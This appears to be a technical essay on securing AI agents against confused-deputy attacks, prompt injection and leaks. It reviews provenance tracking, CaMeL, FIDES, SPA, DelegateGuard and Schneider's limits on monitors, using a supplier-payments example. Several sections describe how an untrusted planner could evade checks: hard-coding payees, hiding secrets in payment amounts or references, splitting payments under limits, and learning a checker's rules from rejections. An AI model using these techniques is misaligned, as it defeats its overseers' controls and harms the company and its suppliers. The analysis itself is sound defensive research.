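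Rajani and colleagues distinguish the two examples with *H* from Hardy's case by how the adversary designates the target. The Tymshare customer explicitly told the compiler which file to write to. Capabilities prevent this because the customer would have to hand over a capability they do not have. In the examples with *H*, the deputy already holds the capability for good reasons, and the adversary influences only how the deputy uses it. Rules about who may hold a capability do not restrict ordinary numbers or true-or-false values.

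Capabilities alone prevent every attack under two restrictions. Neither the privileged code nor the initial memory may contain a capability to a protected cell that the adversary cannot write to. The deputy then never writes to such a cell, so there is nothing to attack. Rajani and colleagues say these restrictions make the language "useless for almost all practical purposes". In the payments example, the executor would have no capability to pay anybody.

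### Tracking values and choices

Their remedy is to track provenance, a record of which parties influenced a value or a decision. Each value carries a label giving the lowest authority level among the owners of the cells it came from. The system refuses to let the program write a value to a cell if the value's label is lower than the authority level of the cell's owner.

A simple version tracks only the values. It stops the deputy from copying *A* into *H*, because whatever the program reads from *A* has a low label. It does not stop the deputy from choosing between 41 and 42, because both numbers are part of the deputy's own code and have the highest label.

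The full version also keeps a label for the program's current position. When the program enters a branch or a loop, the system lowers that label to match the condition that led there, and it restores the old label afterwards. The system allows a write only if the labels of both the value and the position are high enough. Since *A* decides which branch runs, the system refuses to write either 41 or 42 to *H*. Rajani and colleagues proved that full tracking prevents every confused-deputy attack in their language, with no restrictions on the privileged code or the initial memory. Tracking only values takes much less computation, but its general guarantee requires that privileged code hold no capabilities to protected cells.

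Full tracking also blocks some harmless writes, because it enforces a stronger property called non-interference. Under non-interference, the final contents of the protected cells must not depend on what the unprotected cells contained at the start. A program that copies *A* into *H* breaks this rule even if there is no adversary. Language models may answer the same question differently each time, so *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a version of non-interference for AI agents that compares the probabilities of different results.

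### Endorsement

Even Hardy's compiler needs an exception to full tracking. A customer who submits a longer program may owe more, so the customer must have some influence over the billing file. Rajani and colleagues let the programmer mark a stage as endorsed, meaning that the deputy acts on the adversary's input on purpose. The system then skips the provenance check in that stage, and the definition no longer covers the stage. In their example, the endorsed stage calculates the bill from the submitted program, so the customer can change the bill by changing the program but cannot set the figure directly.

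The definition does not require endorsed code to be this careful. It would also exempt an endorsed stage that copied the customer's own figure into the billing file. The proof covers everything except the endorsed stages, so a person has to judge whether those are safe.

When a planner only makes proposals, the exception covers everything of value that the system does. Suppose the planner is the adversary and the company's bank balance is the protected item. The planner has no credentials, so it cannot change the balance directly. The definition therefore requires that its proposals never affect the balance, which would make the planner useless to the company. Full tracking also leads to this result, because the payee, the amount and the decision to pay all come from the planner and carry its low label, so the system blocks every payment unless somebody endorses it.

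*Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (Gallo, 2026) replies to Rajani and colleagues by tracing authority through a graph of causes and effects. Ordinarily, an effect may use no more authority than the request that caused it, however many steps or days separate them. When an effect has several causes, it may use only the authority that all of them carry, much as in Tallam's intersection rule. This prevents the attacks with 41 and 42 whenever the adversary's request carries no authority over *H*. Like Tallam's rule, it also blocks every payment proposed by a planner without authority, unless the company adds an explicit, authorised exception. Gallo's theorem does not cover such exceptions.

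If the company instead gives the planner authority through eight handles, Gallo's rule allows the planner to pay any of the eight suppliers. Gallo points out that non-interference could still forbid this, because non-interference restricts influence as well as authority. Handles therefore determine whose authority a payment uses, but the planner can still choose among the payments they cover.

The head of accounts endorses all of those choices in advance by granting the handles. Someone who approved each payment individually would endorse one choice at a time, and this would be only as safe as that person's judgement. Either way, the fourth premise of the safety argument, that the grants cover only what the overseer authorised, is a claim about what the overseer has endorsed.

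### The choices in 20 payments

Choosing one of eight suppliers takes 3 bits of information, because 2<sup>3</sup> = 8. If the planner proposes 20 payments of a fixed amount, there are 8<sup>20</sup> = 2<sup>60</sup> possible sequences, or about a billion billion. The monitor permits all of them, and the planner selects which one happens. If the planner can also choose any whole amount from 1 to 1,000, each payment has 8,000 possibilities. Specifying one payment then takes about 13 bits, and specifying all 20 takes about 259.

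Many of the 2<sup>60</sup> sequences differ only in their order. If only the number of payments to each supplier matters, there are 888,030 different results, or just under 20 bits. That is still far more than the head of accounts could have considered before granting the handles.

The number of bits measures how much the planner decides, not how much harm it can do. In the example with 41 and 42, a single bit from the adversary determines the whole outcome. The worst of the 888,030 results, in which every payment is at the limit and goes to a supplier who has delivered nothing, would cost the company 20,000.

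The company could limit the damage by copying how the compiler calculates bills. A proposal would contain only an invoice number, and the executor would look up the payee, the amount and the delivery in records that the planner cannot influence. It would reject the payment if the goods had not arrived or the company had already paid. With 20 unpaid invoices for delivered goods, the planner could choose among 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 sets of invoices to pay. This is more than 888,030, but the worst result is much milder because every payment settles a real debt. The planner could still harm a supplier by leaving its invoices unpaid.

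### Protecting a trusted planner from untrusted data

Several recent designs track provenance in AI agents, but most trust the planner and distrust the documents it works with. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, one language model sees the user's request and writes a short program for the task. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts items such as a name or an amount. A separate interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy uses these records to allow or refuse it. CaMeL's designers call the records capabilities, although they do not give anyone the right to use a resource.

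In CaMeL, as in other plan-first designs, a sentence hidden in an invoice cannot add a step to the plan, but it can still make the system extract the wrong amount. CaMeL's policies are meant to catch such values.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planner continue planning as results come in. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture counts as untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and shows the planner only a variable name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text. If it does read the text, its later decisions also count as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments.

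FIDES can also have an isolated model answer a yes-or-no question about the text. The answer is labeled as carrying at most one bit, and a policy may allow the planner to act on it. One bit is too little to contain a malicious instruction, but an adversary who controls it can still choose between the actions that depend on it, as in the example with 41 and 42. FIDES tracks direct data flows but not influence through the choice of action, because Costa and colleagues considered non-interference too restrictive.

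In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent with no policies. None succeeded against FIDES with its policies in force, or against the basic agent when Costa and colleagues added the same policies to it, so FIDES's main advantage was usefulness. On banking tasks without attacks, the basic agent completed 98.8 per cent without policies and 37.5 per cent with them, while FIDES completed 52.5 per cent with them. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says, which the policies are designed to prevent.

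Full tracking leaves more tasks unfinished. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker tracks both values and branches through it. SPA also keeps labels on stored data, so if an agent saves an attacker's account number from an invoice on Monday, the number still counts as untrusted when the user asks it to pay that invoice on Tuesday. Turning on the tracking reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53 to 29 per cent, mainly because many ordinary tasks require acting on outside information.

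These protections can fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of job applications. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database, and it passed into the summary. The last agent received the summary as part of its orders, so it treated the hidden instruction as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps track of where each value came from.

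An attacker can also do harm without adding any step to the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. An agent that operates a computer through its screen needs a plan with many branches, and a fake button on a web page can lead it down a dangerous branch that the plan already contains. The plans for such agents averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that these attacks succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time against a version of CaMeL. Their design, COBRA, fixes in advance which values and destinations each branch may use.

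| Design | Successful attacks | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | 152 with a basic agent, none with FIDES and its policies | Banking tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 52.5% |
| SPA (Girrens and Wang) | 0% on single requests, 0.2% on tasks spread over several requests | Tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% |
| Multi-CaMeL (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, 0.0% with multi-CaMeL | About 25 points fewer tasks completed, or 14 with the two strongest models |
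| COBRA (Zingrillo and colleagues) | 87.8% with a version of CaMeL, 0% with COBRA | 97% benign utility |

The rows come from tests with different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Multi-CaMeL's baseline average of 12.9 per cent comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without protection, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5 per cent. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to GPT-5.5 might still succeed.

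Designers have several ways to recover some of the lost usefulness through endorsement. *Kaer* (2026) restricts an untrusted agent's report to a small data type, so the planner learns only which condition the agent reported. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES with Prudentia, which tells the planner about the policies and lets it ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 per cent of AgentDojo tasks without human intervention, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for a basic agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

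### When the planner is the untrusted party

The guarantees of CaMeL, FIDES, SPA and Prudentia assume an honest planner. Kolluri and colleagues list the planner's model, the user and the tools as trusted. Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures that arise independently of information flow.

The labels build in this assumption. SPA gives any value the planner writes into its plan the same label as the user's request, because the planner has seen only trusted information. CaMeLoT, which checks CaMeL's programs before they run, also treats such values as trusted. One of its rules forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. A planner with its own aims could satisfy this rule by writing a stranger's account number and the amount 900 directly into the program, and only a separate list of approved payees would stop the payment.

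One of FIDES's tests shows the same gap without any malice. The user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o saw a large payment, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description, which FIDES had hidden as untrusted. The policy allowed this because the decision used only trusted data. The labels track where the planner's information came from, so they don't show whether its conclusion was reasonable.

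One correction is to label the planner's own output as untrusted. In SPA, however, the label for the program's position also starts from the label of the user's request. If that label were untrusted, every step would be untrusted, and no tool that requires trusted input could run. The company would again have to endorse each payment or do without the planner.

Prudentia's form of endorsement also protects less when the planner is untrusted. A user who endorses an email with ten jobs has judged the email to be genuine. The planner may then take consequential actions without further approval, whether or not they match the ten jobs. The planner chooses which data to submit for endorsement, too. To guard against the planner, the user would have to endorse its actions rather than the data.

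Some rules still offer protection because they do not depend on the planner's honesty. A list of payees, a limit on amounts and COBRA's limits on destinations still hold if someone other than the planner sets them. FIDES's rule that a tool may send information only to people allowed to read it also applies no matter who decided to send it, though approved channels can leak in other ways. *CONTINUITY* (2026) assumes that the planner may propose anything, and treats each proposal as data until a deterministic verifier admits it. *Agent libOS* does not require a trusted plan either, and lets language-based classifiers veto or escalate an action but never approve one. These designs keep the planner within its grants, which is the weaker conclusion and needs only the first three premises.

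*Trident* (2026) defines metered influence as an enforced limit on what a planner learns from untrusted data over a whole task. A company could apply this idea to the planner's own influence on outcomes by requiring a review after the planner had made a certain number of free choices. This would limit how much the planner decides between reviews, but a single choice could still have serious consequences.

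Requiring a complete plan in advance also helps against an untrusted planner. The planner must commit to the plan before it sees the documents, and a checker can examine every branch before any money moves. CaMeLoT can require that one step always come before another, such as a delivery check before each payment. The planner could satisfy such a rule by including the check and ignoring its result, so the executor must also confirm that the check passed before it pays.

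How a system handles a rejected plan matters more when the planner is untrusted. CaMeLoT returns a description of how the plan broke the rules and requests a repair. This feedback helps an honest planner, but it also shows a dishonest one what the checker tests for. SPA ends the request and returns nothing to the planner, so the planner cannot keep revising a bad plan until it passes. However, the planner gets another chance if the user retries the request.

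## Information that leaves through approved channels

The values and choices in a proposal can also carry information out of the company. To do its job, the planner reads every supplier's invoices and order records, so it knows what each supplier charges. The company would not want the paper merchant to learn a rival's prices, but the planner could include one of them in a payment to the merchant, in the reference field (the short text that appears on a bank statement). If the payee and the amount pass the monitor's checks, the executor sends the payment with that text.

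### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. Even if the customer gives the program only the data it needs, the program may still leak that data. Lampson pointed out that a program that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign. In the payments example, the company is the customer and the planner is the program. The recipient of the leaked information might be a supplier who hid an instruction in an invoice.

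Lampson sorted the ways out into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write and its owner can later read, such as a file. Even a file the program may only read can serve, if the owner's program can test whether it is open.
- Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services.
- Covert channels are effects that nobody meant to carry information, such as how much the program slows the computer down.

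Access controls can close storage channels if the designers find them all, but they cannot close a legitimate channel such as the bill, which the owner has to receive. Lampson estimated that a strict format could reduce the information in a bill to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much stronger measures.

An approved payment is a legitimate channel. The head of accounts limited who receives it and how large it can be, but nobody limited what information it could carry to the recipient.

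Lampson's remedy was masking, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The customer even writes the program's bill, which Lampson compared to a purchase order. The seller publishes its prices, the customer works out the total, and the seller can refuse the job. If a company's planner proposes only an invoice number and the executor looks up the rest, the company is already masking the payee and the amount. Lampson also required a confined program to keep nothing from one use to the next. A planner that keeps memory between tasks could read a price in March and pass it on in June.

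### What DelegateGuard checks

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) shows how far control over AI agents' permissions can go towards stopping leaks. In its opening example, a user asks an agent to summarise a confidential contract. The agent gives the formatting to a helper agent, but a malicious clause in the contract tells the helper to send the contract's restrictive terms to an outside web address. DelegateGuard is a reference monitor that checks every such attempt to move data against a seven-part grant.

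| Part of the grant | Payments example |
|---|---|
| Holder (*h*) | The planner |
| Purpose (*p*) | Paying supplier invoices |
| Labels (*L*), the kinds of data the holder may move | Invoices and order records |
| Operations (*O*) | Pay |
| Destinations (*S*) | The eight suppliers |
| Depth (*d*), which limits further delegation | 0 |
| Revocation (*r*) | Not revoked |

Suppose an agent *h*<sub>a</sub> proposes, for purpose *p*<sub>a</sub>, to perform operation *o*<sub>a</sub> and send data with labels *L*<sub>a</sub> to destination *s*<sub>a</sub>. The monitor allows this only if

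*h*<sub>a</sub> = *h*, *p*<sub>a</sub> ⪯ *p*, *o*<sub>a</sub> ∈ *O*, *L*<sub>a</sub> ⊆ *L* and *s*<sub>a</sub> ∈ *S*,

and if nobody has revoked the grant or any grant it came from. The symbol ⪯ means that one purpose is the same as another or falls under it, as formatting a summary falls under summarising a contract.

An agent can delegate part of its grant to another agent, but only by narrowing it. The new grant must satisfy

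*p*′ ⪯ *p*, *L*′ ⊆ *L*, *O*′ ⊆ *O*, *S*′ ⊆ *S* and *d*′ < *d*.

A grant with a depth of zero allows no delegation. Every permitted transfer therefore traces back to something the user authorised, through a chain of grants that narrows at each step from the user's authorisation. In the contract example, the helper may send information only to the user, so the monitor blocks any transfer to the outside address.

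The test checks labels and destinations separately, so the holder of a grant may send any kind of data it covers to any destination it covers. Under the grant in the table, the planner could send one supplier's order records to another supplier. The company could prevent this with eight grants, each allowing one supplier's records to go only to that supplier, as long as the labels stayed accurate after the planner had read all the records together.

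### Why a monitor of this kind must allow some leaks

Tran-Truong and colleagues study monitors that base their decisions on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, and ignore the content and volume of what leaves. Their Proposition 1 proves that, for any such monitor and any authorised destination visible to outsiders, some sequence of events exists in which the monitor permits a secret to leave through that destination.

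The proof starts with an authorised destination *s* that outsiders can see. Because *s* is authorised, the monitor lets the holder send some harmless message *x* there. If the same holder instead sends a secret *y* with the same purpose, labels, operation and destination, the monitor must permit that too, because it ignores content and volume. An outsider watching *s* then reads the secret.

The proof keeps the labels the same, so it applies to secrets of a kind the grant already covers. It applies to other secrets only if the agent can omit or falsify their labels. In DelegateGuard's intended design, the software that fetches the data attaches the labels so that agents cannot remove them.

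The result means that an overseer cannot close a channel of this kind by adding more detail about who may act, for what purpose and on whose behalf. In the payments example, every destination is visible to an outsider because each supplier sees its own payments. The monitor checks only one piece of content, the amount, and only against a limit.

### An adversary that mostly stays within its grant

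Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the limit with 26 attacks. In some, the agent requested a destination or power outside its grant, but in most it stayed within the grant. For example, an agent might omit the labels from secret data, pass a secret to another agent through shared memory, or put it in an approved output that outsiders could read. For this test, they let the untrusted agent declare its own labels.

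| Protection | Attacks that leaked a secret (of 26) | Legitimate outputs blocked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| List of allowed destinations | 3 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |
| Content filter | 0 | 4 |

All three leaks through DelegateGuard came from the same task, in which an agent reviews code that contains an undisclosed security flaw and posts a public comment. An agent under an attacker's control could use that comment to reveal the flaw. The other four tasks sent their results only to the user or to internal records.

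The low number of leaks therefore partly reflects the choice of tasks. The researchers ran 84 attacks on three further tasks with visible destinations, and 36 succeeded, but none did when they treated every legitimate destination as internal. A company whose agents mostly write to outsiders should expect results closer to 36 of 84 than to 3 of 26.

The same three secrets also leaked under a simple list of allowed destinations, so DelegateGuard's extra detail did not help against these attacks. It did help in two other tests, one where an agent tried to send data after the user had cancelled the task, and one where it tried to send the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard refused all ten attempts, which the list had permitted.

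The content filter let no secrets through, but it blocked four of the five legitimate outputs because they contained confidential material. A summary of a confidential contract, for example, has to include some of the contract. The leak result is also a best case, because the filter looked for a marker that the researchers had planted in each secret. An agent could leave the marker out by paraphrasing or encoding the secret.

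A separate test shows how much depends on the person who writes the grant. When the grant covered only what each task needed, none of 45 attacks succeeded. The researchers then kept the same monitor but added one outside web address to the allowed destinations, as someone might for convenience, and 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The other 15 failed because they relied on grants that the user had revoked. Most other mistakes in the grant either had no effect or blocked legitimate work, which people would probably notice.

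These tests are weak evidence of how often a current AI system would attempt a leak. The two main models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, are small and old, and they proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, respectively. The monitor blocked all of those proposals. In longer conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, attacks leaked secrets in 38 of 45 runs without DelegateGuard and nine of 45 with it, and all nine leaks happened in code reviews. The researchers also built four of the five kinds of task from templates, so those tasks are tidier than real office work. Proposition 1 does not depend on these tests, because it holds whichever model writes the message.

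### Releasing information on purpose

A company cannot forbid every flow of confidential information, because paying an invoice reveals something to the supplier. The usual solution is declassification, which means deliberately releasing protected information through a given channel. An attacker may then be able to use the release for something else.

Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed robust declassification to deal with this risk. A system has the property if an attacker cannot affect what information it releases or whether it releases any. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a one-line program:

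if *x* then *y* := declassify(*z*)

Here *z* is secret and anyone can read *y*. An attacker who can change *x* decides whether the secret comes out, and one who can copy a different secret into *z* decides which secret comes out. If the attacker can change neither variable, the release is robust.

More exactly, let *V*(*m*, *a*) be what the attacker sees when the system's memory contains *m* and the attacker runs code *a*. The system is robust if, for all memories *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> and all attacks *a* and *a*′,

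*V*(*m*<sub>1</sub>, *a*) = *V*(*m*<sub>2</sub>, *a*) implies *V*(*m*<sub>1</sub>, *a*′) = *V*(*m*<sub>2</sub>, *a*′).

In other words, if an attacker cannot tell two memories apart with one attack, they cannot do so with any other. An attacker who interferes therefore learns no more than one who only watches, so the designer can check what the system releases when nobody interferes, without imagining every attack. The full definition makes allowances for programs that never finish, and it does not account for how long programs take.

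A login program has to reveal whether a password was right, which releases a little secret information. An attacker might get the program to treat some other secret as the stored password, so that its answer reveals whether a guess about that secret was correct. Myers and colleagues give rules that a compiler can use to reject such programs. The rules allow a release only if the attacker could not have influenced either the value or the decision to release it.

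A payment with a free-text reference fails the definition. Suppose two versions of the company's records differ only in the price a rival charges for paper. If the planner is honest, the paper merchant sees a payment of 740 with an invoice number in both cases. If the planner writes the rival's price in the reference, the payment the merchant sees differs between the two versions. The planner chooses both what information leaves and whether to propose the payment, so the compiler's rules would reject every release it writes.

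Robustness in this strict form is often too demanding. Myers and colleagues describe a seller with two pieces of confidential information who lets the customer choose which one to buy. The customer affects what the program releases, but the seller doesn't mind. Myers and colleagues therefore let the programmer endorse specific inputs, and they require robustness for everything else. The company could endorse the planner's choice of which invoice to pay without endorsing the text the planner writes.

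Even a fully robust release may be a mistake, because the definition does not consider whether the company should release the information at all.

### How much one payment can carry

Criminals already use payment text fields to threaten and stalk victims and to communicate without attracting police attention, according to *Preventing misuse and criminal communication through payment text fields*, guidance from AUSTRAC, Australia's financial crime regulator.

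Suppose the payment's reference field holds 18 characters, each a letter, a digit or a space. There are 37<sup>18</sup> possible references, so the planner can send about 94 bits in one payment, which is more than enough for a rival's name and price.

Removing the reference does not close the channel, because the amount can also carry a message. A payment of up to 1,000, specified to the penny, can take 100,000 values, so it can carry about 16.6 bits. The planner could tell the merchant that a rival charges 612.35 by proposing a payment of that amount, though the company would probably notice that it did not match the invoice. A more careful planner could propose paying 740.37 on an invoice for 740 to report that a rival offers a discount of 37 per cent. The extra 37 pence might pass for a rounding error.

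| What the planner chooses | Possibilities | Information in one payment |
|---|---|---|
| An 18-character reference | 37<sup>18</sup> | 93.8 bits |
| Any amount up to 1,000, to the penny | 100,000 | 16.6 bits |
| Only the pence | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| The day of payment, within 30 days | 30 | 4.9 bits |
| Whether to pay an invoice today | 2 | 1 bit |

These figures are upper limits, and the planner and the merchant would need a shared way of reading the message. A supplier can provide one by hiding an instruction in an invoice. Even a small leak can do serious harm, since a four-digit security code contains only 13.3 bits and fits into one payment amount.

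### Fixed formats

The most effective way to limit a payment's content is masking, in which the executor fills in every field from trusted records. The planner can still choose whether and when to pay. The company could remove most of that freedom by paying all matching invoices every Friday in numerical order, but then it could not pay early to get a discount and would have little use for a planner.

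*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* describes a less rigid form of this idea. A model may suggest a value, but trusted code has to convert it to a standard form, check it against trusted records and release it for one specific field. The model can suggest values such as a time interval, a file path or an item from a short list, but not a free-text explanation. The code can also reject a correctly formatted value that breaks the policy. The design is meant to keep untrusted text from controlling actions, but the same restrictions reduce what an agent can send out.

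A short list of standard remarks keeps some of the usefulness of free text. The company might let the planner attach one of 16 remarks to a payment, such as "part payment" or "goods damaged". Each choice carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits, compared with 94 for free text. This bound holds only if the recipient already understands the list, as Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) point out in *L3M*, which describes a system for running AI agents. If the planner writes the 16 remarks itself, their text can carry a message too. A fixed list also prevents the planner from sending a useful remark that nobody anticipated, such as an explanation of which boxes arrived wet.

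Eisenach and colleagues split the work between two agents when the text has to vary. The first can read private files but has no internet access, and the second can search the internet but cannot see the files. If the first agent sends the second a single message of *k* bytes, at most 8*k* bits of private information can get out, however much the second agent then reads and writes online. The message must always have the same length, or its length would also carry information. Any other route between the agents, including timing, must be closed or counted toward the limit.

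### Quotas

A quota limits the total amount of information the planner can send and lets the planner decide how to use that allowance. Eisenach and colleagues have designed one but not yet built it. The system would count how many bytes of each kind of confidential data an agent had read, and how many bytes it had sent since. The agent cannot have leaked more than the smaller of the two totals. For example, an agent that reads 64 confidential bytes and then sends two 50-byte messages has leaked at most 64 bytes, even though it sent 100.

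The count has to include reading because a language model mixes everything it reads, and nobody can tell afterwards which source each word came from. For the same reason, the system would count each outgoing message in full against every kind of confidential data the agent had read. *GIF* (2026) tries to measure the flow more precisely by calculating how much small changes in a piece of input affect a model's output. Almost any part of the input may have a slight effect, so a rule that allowed no influence would block nearly everything. A policy that used this measurement could intervene only when the influence was large.

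A quota on bits is useful only if honest work needs far fewer bits than a harmful leak. If the planner sets every amount to the penny, 20 payments could carry 332 bits. A quota that allowed those payments would also let the planner leak two 128-bit encryption keys, while one small enough to protect a four-digit code would block even a single payment. If the planner can choose only one of 16 remarks for each payment, 20 payments carry 80 bits, which makes a tight quota more practical. That quota would still not protect the code, which the planner could send in four payments.

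### Content checks

Checking the content of each output gives the planner the most flexibility, since it can write anything as long as the check finds no secrets. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate language model compares the proposed output with the protected records and approves it only if the two are unrelated in meaning. The rest of the system tracks which records are protected, so an attacker who deceives the model still cannot change which records are protected. Leaks were rare in the tests, but the paper acknowledges that the model's mistakes could cause them.

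A check of this kind is poorly suited to a planner that hides information. The figure 740.37 has no obvious connection to a rival's discount, so a model that compares meanings has no basis for flagging it. Comparing the amount with the invoice is simpler and catches the extra 37 pence, whatever they mean. Checking one message at a time may also miss a pattern. AUSTRAC's *New financial crime guides* warn that text that looks legitimate may appear suspicious when it comes with many small, frequent payments.

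A person can check the content of a message before approving its release. In *Agent libOS*, each approval covers one exact message from one agent to one destination, and works only once, so the planner cannot change the message after approval or send it to someone else. But the approver has to read every message and may not recognise a coded one. The system also has no control over what the recipient does with the information.

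The company can avoid much of this trouble by limiting what the planner reads. It could run a separate planner for each supplier, with access only to that supplier's records and no shared memory. The planner that proposes payments to the paper merchant would then have no rival's price to reveal, even in a free-text reference field. But it also could not tell the head of accounts that a rival sells the same paper for less.

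## Approved steps that add up to an unapproved result

Several payments can each be acceptable and still add up to something the overseer would have refused. Suppose the paper merchant sends an invoice for 5,000. The head of accounts set the limit of 1,000 so that a person would review anything larger, and the monitor blocks a single payment of 5,000. But it allows five payments of 1,000, which give the merchant the same total. ScopeGate would allow them too, because its money ceiling applies to each call separately. The planner may split the invoice without bad intentions, since that is an obvious way to finish the task after a refusal.

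The overseer authorised each of these five payments but not their combined result, so the fourth premise, that the grants cover only what the overseer authorised, is false of the five together. A monitor that checks payments one at a time permits any sequence of acceptable payments. The overseer therefore has to consider which sequences a grant allows, even when no other program responds to the payments.

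### A running total

The simplest repair is to have the monitor remember what it has already approved. Suppose the head of accounts is willing to let each supplier receive up to 2,000 a month without a person's approval. The monitor then keeps a total *t* for each supplier, which starts the month at 0. When the planner proposes paying a supplier an amount *a*, the monitor applies two rules:

- If *a* is above 0 and at most 1,000, and *t* + *a* is at most 2,000, allow the payment and change *t* to *t* + *a*.
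- Otherwise, refuse the payment and leave *t* as it is.

This is a small state machine, a mechanism whose response depends on both its stored state and the latest input. It refuses the third payment to the paper merchant.

| Proposal | Total before | Total if allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First payment of 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | Allowed |
| Second payment of 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | Allowed |
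| Third payment of 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Refused |

The monitor has to finish updating the total before it checks the next proposal. If two proposals arrived together when the total was 1,000 and the monitor checked both against that figure, it would allow both, and the merchant would receive 3,000.

Even a correct total misses some ways of splitting a payment. If the paper merchant and a printing firm on the list have the same owner, the planner can send that owner 4,000 in a month, or 16,000 if the same person owns all eight suppliers. The monitor could keep a total for each owner, but it would need a reliable record of who owns each supplier, which payment instructions don't contain. The planner could also pay 2,000 on 31 March and another 2,000 on 1 April. A total over the previous 30 days would prevent this, but somebody has to think of each case in advance.

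The rule also takes effect late. By the time the monitor blocks the third payment, the merchant has already received 2,000 towards an invoice that the head of accounts wanted to examine first.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor with a perfect memory has limits. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works them out precisely for monitors that follow a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

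Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens, where every violation shows up at a definite point and nothing afterwards can undo it. A policy has to meet three conditions to qualify:

- It judges each run of the program separately, without comparing it to other runs.
- If a run has broken the policy so far, every continuation of that run also breaks it.
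- If a run breaks the policy, some finite opening part of the run already does.

Each condition follows from a limit on the monitor. It observes only one run. It cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will repair it, because the program might stop before then. It also cannot wait forever for evidence before deciding.

A ban on sending messages after reading a file qualifies. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and in the second it refuses every message. The monthly limit of 2,000 also qualifies, because the violation happens at a definite point, the third payment. Consistent with Schneider's result, a monitor could therefore have stopped the split payment, but the company had not given it a rule about totals.

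By contrast, no monitor of this kind can ensure that the company eventually pays every genuine invoice. However long an invoice has been waiting, the planner might still propose paying it tomorrow, so there is never a point at which the policy has definitely failed. Schneider gives the similar example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until it delivers the service, but the seller can respond by doing nothing. A 30-day deadline would fix a point at which the policy has failed, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it, because the deadline would pass even if the monitor stopped the program.

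Information flow falls outside for a different reason. Whether the payment of 740.37 reveals a rival's discount of 37 per cent depends on what the planner would have paid if the discount had been 20 per cent. The pence carry information if it would have paid 740.20, but not if it would have paid 740.37 anyway. The monitor has only the run that happened, so it can't make this comparison. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter policy, which also stops some harmless runs. For example, the ban on messages after reading a file blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

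Approved steps can add up to an unapproved result, but if a system runs two monitors and each can stop the program, the program's behavior satisfies both policies. The company can therefore add a limit on the running total without weakening its limit on single payments. It can also write several short rules, which are easier to check than one long one.

All such rules depend on complete mediation, which means checking every relevant action. Schneider points out that the ban on messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way the program can send one. Similarly, the running total has to include refunds and card payments.

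### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can alter a program's actions as well as stop them. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can suppress actions and insert others. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions, report to the program that they have succeeded, and carry them all out once the series satisfies the policy. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

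In the payments example, the monitor could collect proposals until the planner marked the batch as complete, then add them up. It would find a total of 5,000 and release nothing, so the merchant would not receive the first 2,000. The planner could still divide the payments among several batches, so the monitor would also have to keep its running total across batches.

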